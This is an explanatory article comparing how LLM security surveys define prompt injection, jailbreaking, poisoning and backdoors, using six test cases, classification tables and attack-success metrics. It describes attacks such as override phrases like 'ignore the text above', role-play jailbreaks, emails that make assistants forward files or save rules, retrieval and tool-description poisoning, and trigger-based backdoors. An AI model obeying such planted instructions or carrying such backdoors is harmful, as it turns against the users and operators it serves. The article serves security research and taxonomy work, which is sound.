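# Inconsistent attack taxonomies in LLM security surveys and their effect on benchmarks

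## What do injection, jailbreak, poisoning and backdoor mean, and what is an attack taxonomy?

An attack on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind assistants like ChatGPT, is a deliberate attempt to make the model act against the wishes of its developers, operators or users. Four names for such attacks recur throughout the research. Broadly, a *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those it should obey. A *jailbreak* gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. *Poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from, and a *backdoor* is hidden behavior that a chosen trigger activates.

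An *attack taxonomy* is a scheme that sorts attacks into named categories by stated rules. Survey writers and standards bodies have created many taxonomies that define injection, jailbreak, poisoning and backdoor differently, so an attack that counts as an injection in one survey may count as a jailbreak or as poisoning in another. Knowing how a model is trained and how an application supplies its input helps explain how this can happen.

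### From training data to a running application

Developers train an LLM in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, much of it scraped from the web. The later stages use smaller, more selective datasets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes these stages using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. In that example, developers tune the model on a small set of ideal answers, train a second model on human comparisons between answers, and use the second model's scores as a reward for further training. The model learns to follow instructions in these later stages, and also to refuse some of them. "Safety training" usually means the training to refuse.

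A company often builds its product on a model it did not train, and writes a *system prompt* for it, a block of plain-language instructions such as "You are a helpful financial assistant". When someone uses the product, the application joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message, in that order, into one long text. Many applications also add outside material, such as web pages, emails, or passages fetched from a document store because they seem relevant to the question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Some add notes kept from earlier sessions. An *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, adds the result of each action to the text and then chooses its next action.

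An LLM receives the system prompt, the user's message and any outside text, such as an email, in a single stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A developer may intend the rules in the system prompt to outrank a stranger's email, but the model receives both as text. Developers can mark the boundaries, for instance by wrapping the user's message in tags, but the tags are also text in the same stream.

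The NIST taxonomy lists four capabilities an attacker may have. With *training data control*, the attacker inserts or alters some of the data the model learns from, for example by buying expired web domains that a published dataset still links to and changing their content. *Model control* means altering the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, for example by offering a doctored model for others to build on. *Query access* means the attacker can type into the system as a user. *Resource control* means the attacker can edit something the system will later read.

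In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish seven kinds of attacker, including insiders with access to logs and prompts, and suppliers who tamper with plug-ins. They add that one person can be several of these in turn. For example, an attacker can start as an ordinary user, plant a web page, wait for an agent to retrieve it, and use the agent's subsequent actions to gain further access.

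### Where the four words come from

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was instructed to translate English text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore those directions and output a silly sentence, which GPT-3 followed. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and proposed the name "prompt injection".

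Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in software that uses databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who enters part of a command instead of a name can get the database to execute it. Programmers fix this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix in GPT-3, but added a note in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

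According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on May 3, four months before it was named. The name stuck, along with the idea that joining trusted and untrusted text is what makes something an injection, regardless of the attacker's goal.

The first experiments soon distinguished attacks by goal. In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied two goals a hostile user might have when attacking an application built on GPT-3: *goal hijacking*, which makes the application print a sentence of the user's choosing, and *prompt leaking*, which makes it reveal its own instructions. Short handwritten commands that needed no technical skill achieved success rates of up to 70.0% for goal hijacking and up to 23.6% for prompt leaking across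 35 application prompts taken from OpenAI's examples page.

In the attacks described so far, the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which the user is the victim. An attacker can put instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository and wait for an LLM application to read them on someone else's behalf. The paper called this *indirect prompt injection*, and the older kind became *direct*. One of the paper's delivery methods blurs the distinction, because the attacker inserts text into something that the victim copies from a website and pastes into ChatGPT.

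The term *jailbreak* comes from phones. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) dates the phone sense to 2007 and the first iPhone, and *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device. Hobbyists then applied the word to chatbots. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described a website, started early that year by a 22-year-old student, where visitors submitted prompts that got round ChatGPT's refusals and voted on how well they worked. The metaphor fits because the chatbot user also wants to remove limits that the maker put on a product. The metaphor does not include untrusted text from outside.

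*Jailbroken* (2023) soon gave "jailbreak" a more exact definition. It starts with a prompt P that asks for a *restricted behavior*, something developers have trained the model to avoid. A jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P. In the paper's example, P asks which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. The definition depends on the attacker's goal and on the model having safety training to defeat.

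The other two terms, poisoning and backdoor, are older than LLMs. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that learned to recognize computer worms from network traffic. Attackers generated fake suspicious traffic, and the program learned the wrong signatures. An attack on spam filters followed two years later. The attacker sends spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and a filter that trains on it begins to block legitimate messages. In both cases the attacker corrupts the training data, which causes the system to make mistakes after training.

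According to NIST, machine-learning backdoors began in 2017 with the BadNets attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label, so it misclassified any image carrying the patch. A backdoor attack therefore involves planting an association during training and presenting the trigger, here the patch, during use. Among the attacks on conventional classifiers that Vassilev and colleagues review, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the later input. In ordinary software security, "backdoor" has an older meaning, a concealed way into a system, which doesn't involve triggers or training. LLM researchers use this sense too. Greshake and colleagues, for example, warn that a model connected to a company's infrastructure could be a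 backdoor for intruders.

### Sorting attacks and counting them

A taxonomy needs at least one *axis*, a single property by which it sorts attacks. Possible axes include the attacker's goal, the entry channel and the stage of the model's lifecycle. The choice depends partly on what the author wants the taxonomy to do. Greshake and colleagues, for instance, sorted by the resulting threat (fraud, malware, data theft and so on) rather than by technique, because they expected techniques to change.

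Some schemes use several axes at once. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) use five in the main table of *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*: the type of model or system, the source through which the attack enters, the attacker's access to the model's internals, the type of attack, and the goal. They call the last four together the *threat model*. A threat model is generally a description of who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. In one of the survey's examples, a seller hides text in a product page so that a shopper's browser assistant will recommend the product. The seller controls only that page, the text enters when the assistant reads the page, and the aim is a sale. A defender who knows this can see that screening what the shopper types will not help.

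A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of test attacks or tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that lets people compare models or defenses. The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts or attack goals judged successful:

ASR = successes ÷ attempts (or goals) × 100%

An attack success rate is simple to calculate, but it depends on which attacks researchers include in the category. In the goal-hijacking tests by Perez and Ribeiro, attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time when the sentence to be printed expressed hatred of humans and 70.0% of the time when it was harmless. For prompt leaking, the rate rose from 2.9% to 23.6% when the attacker asked the model to spell-check its instructions instead of printing them. These numbers all come from one study of one family of models.

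### Six test cases

Competing definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same examples. The six simple examples below cover most of the disputed cases.

| Case | What happens | Who supplies the text or data | When it enters | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A user frames a request as a scene in a play, and a plain chatbot gives content it normally refuses | The user | During the conversation | Content that safety training rules out |
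| B | A customer talks a shop's assistant into promising a discount that the shop forbids | The user | During the conversation | Breaking a rule of the business |
| C | A received email tells an assistant to forward a file to the sender | An outsider | When the assistant reads the email | An immediate action against the user's interest |
| D | A received email makes an assistant save a rule, such as always recommending one hotel | An outsider | When the assistant reads the email; the rule acts in later sessions | Lasting influence |
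| E | A document planted in a searchable store steers the answers to one question | Anyone who can add to the store | Before the question; the model reads it when the question comes | One chosen answer |
| F | Planted training examples teach a model to behave in a chosen way whenever a certain phrase appears | Someone who can influence the training data | Before release; the phrase arrives during use | Behavior on demand |

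A and B have the same attacker and the same channel, but they break different rules. A breaks a rule that the model developer built in by training, while B breaks one that the shop wrote in a system prompt. Safety training would not stop a model from promising ten percent off.

C and D could be the same email with one line changed. Greshake and colleagues foresaw both, describing assistants that act on instructions in emails and attackers who make an injection persist by copying it into the model's memory. In D, though, the harm comes after the email has gone. D partly resembles F in this way, but what the attacker plants is stored in a saved note in D and in the model's parameters in F.

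E is awkward in another way, because the document need not contain any instruction. A false statement about a museum's opening hours would be enough if the application retrieves it and the model bases its answer on it.

### One attack, several names

Programmers borrowed the term *injection* from databases to describe how an attack gets into a system. Chatbot users borrowed *jailbreak* from phones to describe escaping a model's limits. Machine-learning researchers already used *poisoning* for tampering with what a model learns from, and *backdoor* for behavior that a signal triggers. Nobody designed these terms as a set, and all four can apply to a single attack.

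In Case F, the clearest example, Vassilev and colleagues describe planted training data that turns a word or phrase into a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. The attack is poisoning by its method, a backdoor by its behavior and a jailbreak by its result. Case E could also take more than one name, since Greshake and colleagues themselves wrote of injecting prompts into document stores "by poisoning the input data". Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. Their example is an indirect injection that arrives in a poisoned document, leaks the system prompt and then misuses a tool.

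A scheme that gives each attack one label needs a rule for which property takes priority, and the early literature already disagreed on this. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) describes jailbreaking as a process that "employs prompt injection" to get round safety features. Willison (2024) objected to people saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking and, in a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, argued that an attack is not prompt injection unless someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. If the plain chatbot in case A has no system prompt, the attack on it is a prompt injection under the first account but not the second.

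## How do surveys separate prompt injection from jailbreaking?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking can relate in five ways. They can be separate, with no attacks in common. Jailbreaking can be a kind of prompt injection, or the reverse. The two can partly overlap, so that they share some attacks but each also has its own. Finally, an author can merge them under a single name.

All but the last of these appear in ten surveys and taxonomies published between April 2025 and October 2026. The ten were picked by hand, without a systematic search, so the counts describe only these ten. Three keep the categories separate, two treat jailbreaking as a kind of injection, one treats injection as a kind of jailbreaking, and two let the categories overlap. The other two define jailbreaking without referring to injection.

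### Separate categories

The easiest property to check is how the attacker's text reaches the model. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a tree with 507 end points. They count an attack as prompt injection when the instructions come through external data, such as a web page, a file or a tool description, and as jailbreaking when the attacker interacts with the model directly. Jailbreaking takes up 316 of the end points and prompt injection 47, partly because jailbreaking here includes many attacks that other authors would call injection, such as "instruction hijacking" (27 end points) and unauthorized actions and abuse of an agent's tools (36).

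Iyer and colleagues also define jailbreaking partly by its aim, which is to get past safety alignment and produce harmful output. Because they define prompt injection by its channel, an attack can fit neither definition. The customer in case B, who talks a shop's assistant into a forbidden discount, plants nothing in external data and asks for nothing harmful. Case B would most likely count as a jailbreak, because Iyer and colleagues contrast the two categories by channel and treat instruction hijacking as jailbreaking.

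*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead separates the two by how the attacker builds the prompt. It uses "jailbreak" for a prompt that leaves the model's instructions in place but deceives the model into violating them, and "injection" for a prompt that adds content to override those instructions. In its example, a model must never print "hello world". A user jailbreaks the model by telling it that it is a welcome robot and that welcome robots greet every customer with that phrase. A user carries out an injection by asking for the time and then adding an order to ignore the text above and print the phrase.

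Case B would be a jailbreak if the customer invents a scene in which discounts are normal, and an injection if the customer tells the assistant to disregard its rules. The two versions differ only in wording, since the attacker, the channel, the broken rule and the result are the same. A message that does both would be hard to classify.

Liao and colleagues don't apply this distinction consistently. They define jailbreaking as getting around security measures, yet they classify obfuscation, such as misspelling words to get past a filter, as a kind of injection. They also place both categories under a wider heading, "adversarial prompt attack", which covers any manipulation of a prompt that makes the model produce what the attacker wants. Using only that heading would merge injection and jailbreaking into one category, which none of the ten works does outright.

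A third way to separate the terms is to define each by a different criterion. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) defines jailbreaking by its objective, bypassing the model's safeguards. It defines prompt injection by the weakness it exploits, LLMs' poor ability to tell user input from developer instructions. In the survey's example, a user adds an order to ignore all previous system instructions, and the model reveals its hidden instructions. Iyer and colleagues wouldn't call that an injection, because the user typed it. They put stolen system prompts in a separate category, information disclosure.

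Xu and Parhi also give a formula from earlier work for how an attacker builds an injection. In its simplest form, the model receives

sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ

where sᵗ is the application's instruction (say, "summarize this email"), xᵗ is the data for that task, sᵉ is the attacker's instruction, xᵉ is any data the attacker's instruction needs, and ⊕ means joining the pieces end to end. The formula needs a legitimate task for the attacker to interrupt. In case A, where someone coaxes a plain chatbot into writing a forbidden scene, there is no such task, so A is a jailbreak only. The shop's assistant in case B has a task and a set of rules, so B is an injection.

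The two tests concern different things, though, so an attack can pass both. Xu and Parhi describe a study of injection attacks on a robot controlled by an LLM. One type of attack is an order that anyone with common sense would recognize as malicious, such as to keep moving until the robot hits a wall. If the developers had trained the model to refuse dangerous orders, the same order would also be a jailbreak. Xu and Parhi present the categories as distinct, but their definitions allow them to overlap.

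### One category inside the other

In *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, Li and Fung argue that it is a mistake to list prompt injection and jailbreaking as parallel categories. They call the taxonomies in earlier surveys "conceptually muddled and inaccurate" because injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective. On this view, an attack that uses injection to jailbreak a model belongs to both categories.

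It's a good objection. They propose treating every attack made through the prompt as injection, with jailbreaking and system prompt theft among its possible goals. Under this definition, Case A is an injection aimed at a jailbreak, whether or not the chatbot has a system prompt to override.

But the remedy doesn't follow from the objection. If technique and objective are different properties, attackers might reach the same objective by another technique, so a jailbreak need not be an injection. Li and Fung's own survey discusses one such attack, weak-to-strong jailbreaking, among the automated methods for achieving prompt injection. The attacker compares two small models, one safe and one made unsafe, and, without injecting any text, uses the difference to shift the probabilities with which a larger model picks its next word.

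Natanzi and Tang write, more cautiously, that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection", and that injection also covers data theft, tool misuse, goal hijacking and prompt leakage. If jailbreaking is a subclass, every jailbreak is an injection, but if it is a goal, attackers may also achieve it without injection. Natanzi and Tang's scheme for coding papers also lists injection and jailbreak as separate types of "attack mechanism", an arrangement that Li and Fung object to. It causes fewer problems here because Natanzi and Tang allow one attack to have several labels.

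Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, nest the categories the other way round, with prompt injection inside jailbreaking. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security survey, and three of the ten works have it in their titles.) They define a jailbreak prompt as any input crafted to make a model violate its guardrails or its instruction hierarchy, the order in which instructions from different sources take precedence. Their guardrails include system messages, so a shop's discount rule is a guardrail, as is the developer's safety training. They list hijacking system instructions and abusing tools among attackers' goals. They include indirect injection only as an "interaction pattern", alongside single-turn and multi-turn conversation.

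The malicious email in case C, which tells an assistant to forward a file, is thus a jailbreak delivered by indirect injection. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues use "jailbreak" more narrowly, for prompts that bypass the model's alignment and induce harmful output. Neither case B nor case C fits that description very well.

### Overlapping categories

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give the most exact account of an overlap, as part of a taxonomy of prompt injections called PIAtlas. They describe what a model reads as

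C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the outside data, such as retrieved documents and tool results. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d as mere information. An attacker puts text into u (direct injection) or into part of d (indirect injection), and the attack works if the model treats that text as an authoritative instruction and violates either the rules in s or what the user wanted.

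Damianakis and Psounis define injection by how it works and jailbreaking by its goal and target. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to get content the model would otherwise refuse. The two authors don't count an attack as an injection if it has no system prompt or user instruction to override, which is in line with Willison's rule about trusted and untrusted text. Making a support bot recommend a competitor, which is almost exactly case B, is an injection but not a jailbreak because it breaks only the application's rules. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, which covers case A. An attack that overrides an application's instructions in order to extract content the model would refuse would be both.

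They also connect the two words to a ranking of authority, which they summarize from several AI companies' documents. The developer's safety rules rank highest, followed by the system prompt, the user, and finally web pages and other outside data, which have no authority. Jailbreaks target the developer's safety rules. Injections let lower-ranked text override any higher-ranked instructions except those rules. The ranking isn't a standard, and companies disagree about parts of it, such as how much weight the model's own earlier replies should have.

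In *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey in the Findings of the ACL conference, Xia, Sun and colleagues argue that dividing threats into jailbreaks and injections creates overlap and redundancy. They cite surveys by Shayegani and colleagues (2023) and Rossi and colleagues (2024) as examples. They prefer to sort attacks by target, with leakage as the main threat to system prompts and jailbreaking as the main threat from user prompts. Injection is then a general method that can serve either purpose, so it still overlaps with jailbreaking.

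One of the attacks they review supports them. It plants harmful content in an external knowledge base, and the model produces forbidden output after retrieving it. The attack is an indirect injection by method and a jailbreak by goal, so a scheme that treats these as separate categories would have to leave one of them out.

Xia and colleagues define injection too broadly. They include typing a harmful request translated into a rare language and adding a computer-generated string of characters to the end of a request. By that definition, nearly every attack that a user types is an injection, including case A. Damianakis and Psounis would say that A is not an injection when the chatbot has no system prompt. The two surveys therefore disagree about the simplest example, even though both describe an overlap between injection and jailbreaking.

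### Surveys that define only jailbreaking

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak without any reference to injection. Like the definition in *Jailbroken*, theirs starts with a request that a safety-trained model would normally refuse, here called P_harm. The attacker disguises it, and the jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(R, P_harm) = true

meaning that the model's response, R, fulfills the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with P_harm because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Case B never gets as far as the judge, because a request for a discount isn't harmful.

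*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) likewise defines jailbreaking as crafting prompts that bypass alignment safeguards and lead to unsafe output. It also mentions that an attacker with access to the system prompt can jailbreak a model by changing that prompt. Li and Fung call the same act "system prompt injection".

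| Survey | Date | Deciding property | Relation between the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | May 2026 | Channel: external data or direct interaction | Separate |
| Liao and colleagues | May 2025 | Wording: deceive the model or override its instructions | Separate, under one shared heading |
| Xu and Parhi | May 2025 | Objective for jailbreaks, exploited weakness for injections | Separate, though the definitions allow overlap |
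| Li and Fung | 2025 | Technique for injections, objective for jailbreaks | Jailbreaking inside injection |
| Natanzi and Tang | June 2026 | Whether the system treats attacker content as instructions | Jailbreaking can be a subclass or goal of injection |
| Hong and colleagues | October 2025 | Violation of guardrails or of the instruction hierarchy | Injection inside jailbreaking |
| Damianakis and Psounis | October 2026 | Mechanism for injections, goal and target for jailbreaks | Partial overlap |
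| Xia and colleagues | 2025 | Method for injections, goal for jailbreaks | Partial overlap |
| Xu and colleagues | May 2026 | Goal: output that fulfills a harmful request | Defines jailbreaking alone |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | April 2025 | Goal: unsafe output despite alignment | Defines jailbreaking alone |

### Case B has no settled name

The classification of cases A, B and C depends heavily on which definition is used. The surveys don't classify these cases themselves, so the entries below are inferences from their text.

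| Relation | Version | A: play scene, plain chatbot | B: forbidden discount | C: email asks for a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, by channel | Iyer and colleagues | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Injection |
| Separate, by wording | Liao and colleagues | Jailbreak | Either one | Injection |
| Separate, by mixed tests | Xu and Parhi | Jailbreak | Injection | Injection |
| Jailbreaking inside injection | Li and Fung | Injection that aims at a jailbreak | Injection | Injection |
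| Injection inside jailbreaking | Hong and colleagues | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak by indirect injection |
| Partial overlap | Damianakis and Psounis | Jailbreak | Injection | Injection |
| Merged | The shared heading of Liao and colleagues | Adversarial prompt attack | Adversarial prompt attack | Adversarial prompt attack |

Leaving aside the merged version, A is always a jailbreak, although Li and Fung would also call it an injection. C always involves injection, although Hong and colleagues would also call it a jailbreak. B is a jailbreak in two rows and an injection in three, and in one row its label depends on what the customer says. B isn't a jailbreak under the definition that Xu, Hu and colleagues use.

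The classification of B varies because B shares its attacker and channel with A but, like C, overrides an application's instructions rather than the model's safety training. Authors who classify attacks mainly by channel group B with A, while those who classify mainly by what the attack overrides group it with C. They classify A and C consistently because each is typical of its category on every property.

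Small changes to B can change its category again. Suppose the shop is a pharmacy, and its system prompt forbids advice that the model's developer also trained it to withhold. A customer who gets that advice has broken both rules with one message, and B becomes a jailbreak under the narrow definitions too. Or suppose the assistant issues a voucher instead of promising a discount. Besides their tree, Iyer and colleagues have a grid that sorts attacks by target and technique. It distinguishes attacks that succeed through harmful output from those that succeed when the model takes an action. Issuing a voucher is clearly an action. Promising a discount is only output, but it's odd to call it harmful in their sense, since their example of harmful output is malware code.

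Merging the categories would end the argument about B, but a single label would hide that the three cases need quite different remedies. A needs safety training that withstands manipulation, B needs a model that ranks the shop's instructions above the customer's, and C needs a model that treats an email as data.

### Arguments for dividing by channel

The channel's main advantage is that people can observe it. An engineer reading a log can see whether the text came from the user or from a web page, without guessing what the attacker wanted or what went wrong inside the model. The channel also shows who is at risk, since the person typing is the attacker in A and B but the victim in C.

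It may also predict the attacker's aim. In the grid that Iyer and colleagues built, 45 of the 49 end points for indirect injection involve hijacking a system or its tools, and the other four involve disrupting a service. Part of this pattern comes from how they set up the grid. The cell for indirect injections that get past safety training is empty because, they explain, such attacks must defeat two defenses at once, so attackers combine two techniques. They acknowledge that people have demonstrated such attacks, and the poisoned knowledge base that Xia and colleagues describe seems to be one.

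Dividing attacks by channel leaves no obvious place for a jailbreak hidden in a document. It also means that the same sentence gets a different name when someone else delivers it. Damianakis and Psounis record the channel separately because an attacker can change it without changing the rest of the attack. Pasted text, as in the copy-and-paste attack that Greshake and colleagues described, is also hard to classify. An outsider wrote the words, but they arrive in the user's own message, so a rule that contrasts external data with direct interaction doesn't settle which category applies. Damianakis and Psounis treat text quoted in a user's message like a web page and give it no authority.

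The biggest drawback is that A and B get the same name. A developer who hears that a product resists jailbreaks in this sense would need to ask whether the claim covers customers who break the shop's rules.

### Arguments for dividing by goal

Dividing attacks by goal makes it clearer who has to fix the problem, since the model's developer is responsible for safety training and the shop for its discount policy. This division also gives researchers a definite test of success, as in the formula from Xu, Hu and colleagues, where the judge compares the answer with the original request.

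Peláez-González and colleagues give another reason to keep the jailbreaking category narrow. They explain jailbreaks by three weaknesses in training: the aims of being helpful and harmless can conflict, pretraining covers material that safety training misses, and in some areas safety training is too thin to withstand small changes to a prompt. These explanations fit case A but not case B, so a survey that counted B as a jailbreak would include attacks that its theory of jailbreaking doesn't cover.

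Whether B is a jailbreak depends on whose rules count. It is one if system messages count as guardrails, as Hong and colleagues have it, but not if only the developer's safety training counts. The two definitions disagree even though both are about the goal of the attack. Under the definition by refusal, the classification also depends on the model. If one chatbot refuses a request and another answers it, a disguised version of the request is a jailbreak on the first and an ordinary question on the second. A collection of jailbreak prompts can therefore go out of date when developers change what their models refuse.

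A label based on the attacker's goal also omits how the attack reaches the model. A company that wants to block jailbreaks may screen what its users type and miss jailbreaks that arrive in retrieved documents.

### Arguments for dividing by mechanism

Damianakis and Psounis argue that an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording while still using the same construction. If they are right, the mechanism is what lasts in an attack and what defenders most need to understand. B and C share a mechanism, in which the model gives a piece of text more authority than it should have. Reliably separating trusted instructions from untrusted input would help with both, but would do little about A on a plain chatbot.

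But the technique is hard to see, and people disagree about it more. Iyer and colleagues had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks. The two models chose the same target in 94.5% of cases but the same combination of target and technique in only 80.5%, and most of the disagreements were about technique. Two human coders who classified 115 attacks agreed on the combination 86.1% of the time. This suggests that targets are easier to identify than techniques, but the comparison overstates the difference. About three quarters of the end points in the grid share one target, so two coders would often agree on the target by chance.

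Surveys that define prompt injection by its mechanism also disagree about what that mechanism is. Damianakis and Psounis require the attacker to override a trusted instruction. Liao and colleagues require the override to come from added content rather than a clever scenario. Xia and colleagues require only that the attacker insert threatening text into the input. Li and Fung describe injection as hijacking the model's "execution flow", and they include an attack that adds no text.

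Outsiders sometimes can't apply even the strictest of these definitions, because companies usually hide their system prompts, as Peláez-González and colleagues point out. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot with a role-play prompt may get the forbidden answer without knowing whether the chatbot had an instruction against it. The test was a jailbreak either way, but it was also an injection only if that instruction existed.

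## How do surveys separate poisoning, backdoors and attacks made through the prompt?

Poisoning and backdoors seem easier to distinguish from prompt injection than jailbreaking is. In the standard account of poisoning and backdoors, an attacker tampers with training, which changes the model's weights (its learned parameters) and causes harm later. An attack through the prompt targets a model that is already trained and leaves its weights unchanged.

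Eight surveys and reviews from 2023 to 2026 differ on whether a backdoor is a kind of poisoning, and on whether either term can apply to an attack that doesn't change the model's weights. These eight were hand-picked, so the counts below apply only to them.

### Is a backdoor a kind of poisoning?

Xu and Parhi call a backdoor "a special type of data poisoning attack", in which the attacker embeds a hidden trigger during training. Natanzi and Tang also treat backdoors as a type of poisoning. By this definition, Case F, where planted examples teach a model to react to a phrase, is both poisoning and a backdoor, while planted data that only makes a model worse is just poisoning.

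This works for F but not for backdoors that need no poisoned data. Xu and Parhi's own chapter on backdoors and data poisoning includes attacks in which someone edits the weights directly. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer exception, which requires no training, in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The attacker builds a module into the model's architecture that adds random noise to the model's layers when it detects the trigger.

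Zhou and colleagues make backdoors the main class and treat poisoning as the usual way to plant one. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025), an attack paper, lists data poisoning as one of four types of backdoor attack, along with weight poisoning, manipulation of the model's hidden states, and attacks on its step-by-step reasoning. The same paragraph of that paper defines backdoor attacks as putting samples with triggers into the training data, which fits only data poisoning.

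In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) nearly treat "poisoning" and "backdoor" as synonyms. They define data poisoning as deliberate manipulation of training data, but add that it involves poisoned data "with triggers". They also list backdoor samples as one method of poisoning among others, such as skewing the data distribution. It's unclear why those other methods count as poisoning if poisoning always needs a trigger.

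In general, neither poisoning nor backdoors can be classed as a subtype of the other. Poisoning is an attack on training, while a backdoor is a behavior of the resulting model. An attacker can poison a model without giving it a backdoor, or give it a backdoor without poisoning any data.

### A systematic review proposes new terms

For *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) selected 65 papers by keyword search and recorded 34 traits of each attack. They found that researchers had taken their vocabulary from work on image classifiers and used it inconsistently. Some used "stealthiness" to mean that the poisoned data is hard to detect, and others to mean that only a small share of the data is poisoned. Some used "poisoning" only for altering data that a victim then trains on, while others also used it for attacks in which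 the attacker trains the model and then hands it over.

Some of the older terms also don't suit models that write text. An attack on a classifier is *targeted* if it aims at a particular wrong label and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do. Neither term fits an attack meant to make a chatbot insert insults into its summaries.

Fendley and colleagues count any attack on training or fine-tuning as poisoning. They call it *data poisoning* if the attacker changes only the data and *model poisoning* if the attacker changes the training procedure. Their threat model describes an attack by four choices: which data points to poison, what trigger to use, what behavior to produce, and how to deploy the attack. If x is a training text and y its label or answer, the attacker replaces the pair with

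(T(x), L(y))

where T adds the trigger and L changes the label. T may insert a fixed string, or it may rewrite the sentence in an unusual grammatical form, so that the form is the trigger.

T may also do nothing, which the review calls an *identity trigger*. For example, an attacker could leave every political question unchanged and alter only the answers, so that the trained model gives slanted answers to ordinary political questions. Because the scheme counts "no change" as a trigger, it doesn't need to separate backdoors from other poisoning.

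The review also proposes six metrics:

- *Attack success rate*: how often the intended behavior appears.
- *Clean performance*: how well the model does on unpoisoned data.
- *Efficiency*: how success and clean performance vary with the share of training data poisoned.
- *Persistence*: the success rate after further training, a defense or a change of task.
- *Clean label*: whether a human would give the poisoned examples the same labels.
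- *Stealthiness*: how well the poisoned data or the poisoned model escapes detection.

Later the review counts seven, because it splits stealthiness in two. The name of one formula, "human label disagreement", is also confusing, because the formula adds one whenever the attacker's label matches the human's and so measures agreement.

Fendley and colleagues leave out attacks on models that are already trained. Their use of "poisoning" is therefore consistent, but it excludes cases D and E, which other authors call poisoning.

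### Poisoning and backdoors that leave the weights alone

The PoisonedRAG attack is much like case E. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a text in the store that the application searches. One part of the text makes the search return it for that question, and the other leads the model to the false answer. Xu and Parhi list PoisonedRAG among "input-based" backdoor attacks, which they define as attacks that modify the training dataset. PoisonedRAG doesn't modify any training data, though it does behave like a backdoor because the system answers normally until someone asks the chosen question.

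Natanzi and Tang call such attacks retrieval poisoning. They also apply "poisoning" to agent memory, tool descriptions and benchmarks, and warn that the word alone is not enough because what is being poisoned varies. Their definition is narrower than their usage, since it requires the attacker to alter data or feedback "so that the model learns" a behavior. A model that reads a planted document learns nothing that lasts once the document is removed. Chen and colleagues also discuss poisoned knowledge bases, but classify a knowledge-base attack under "adaptive and multi-stage attacks" rather than data poisoning.

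*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by the part of the agent they target. It places memory poisoning and contaminated retrieval in the memory layer, and tool poisoning in the "ecosystem" layer, which covers installed tools, packages and downloaded models. In one form of tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the description that an agent reads to learn what a tool does. Iyer and colleagues would call this prompt injection, because they count tool descriptions as external data.

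The meaning of "backdoor" has broadened in the same way. The surveys by Xu and Parhi and by Zhou and colleagues both count as backdoors attacks in which someone offers a customized application with a hidden rule in its prompt, such as to label any sentence containing a certain word as positive. These attacks leave the model unmodified. They also fall outside the stricter definitions of prompt injection, because the attacker writes the application's prompt and the rule doesn't override any trusted instruction.

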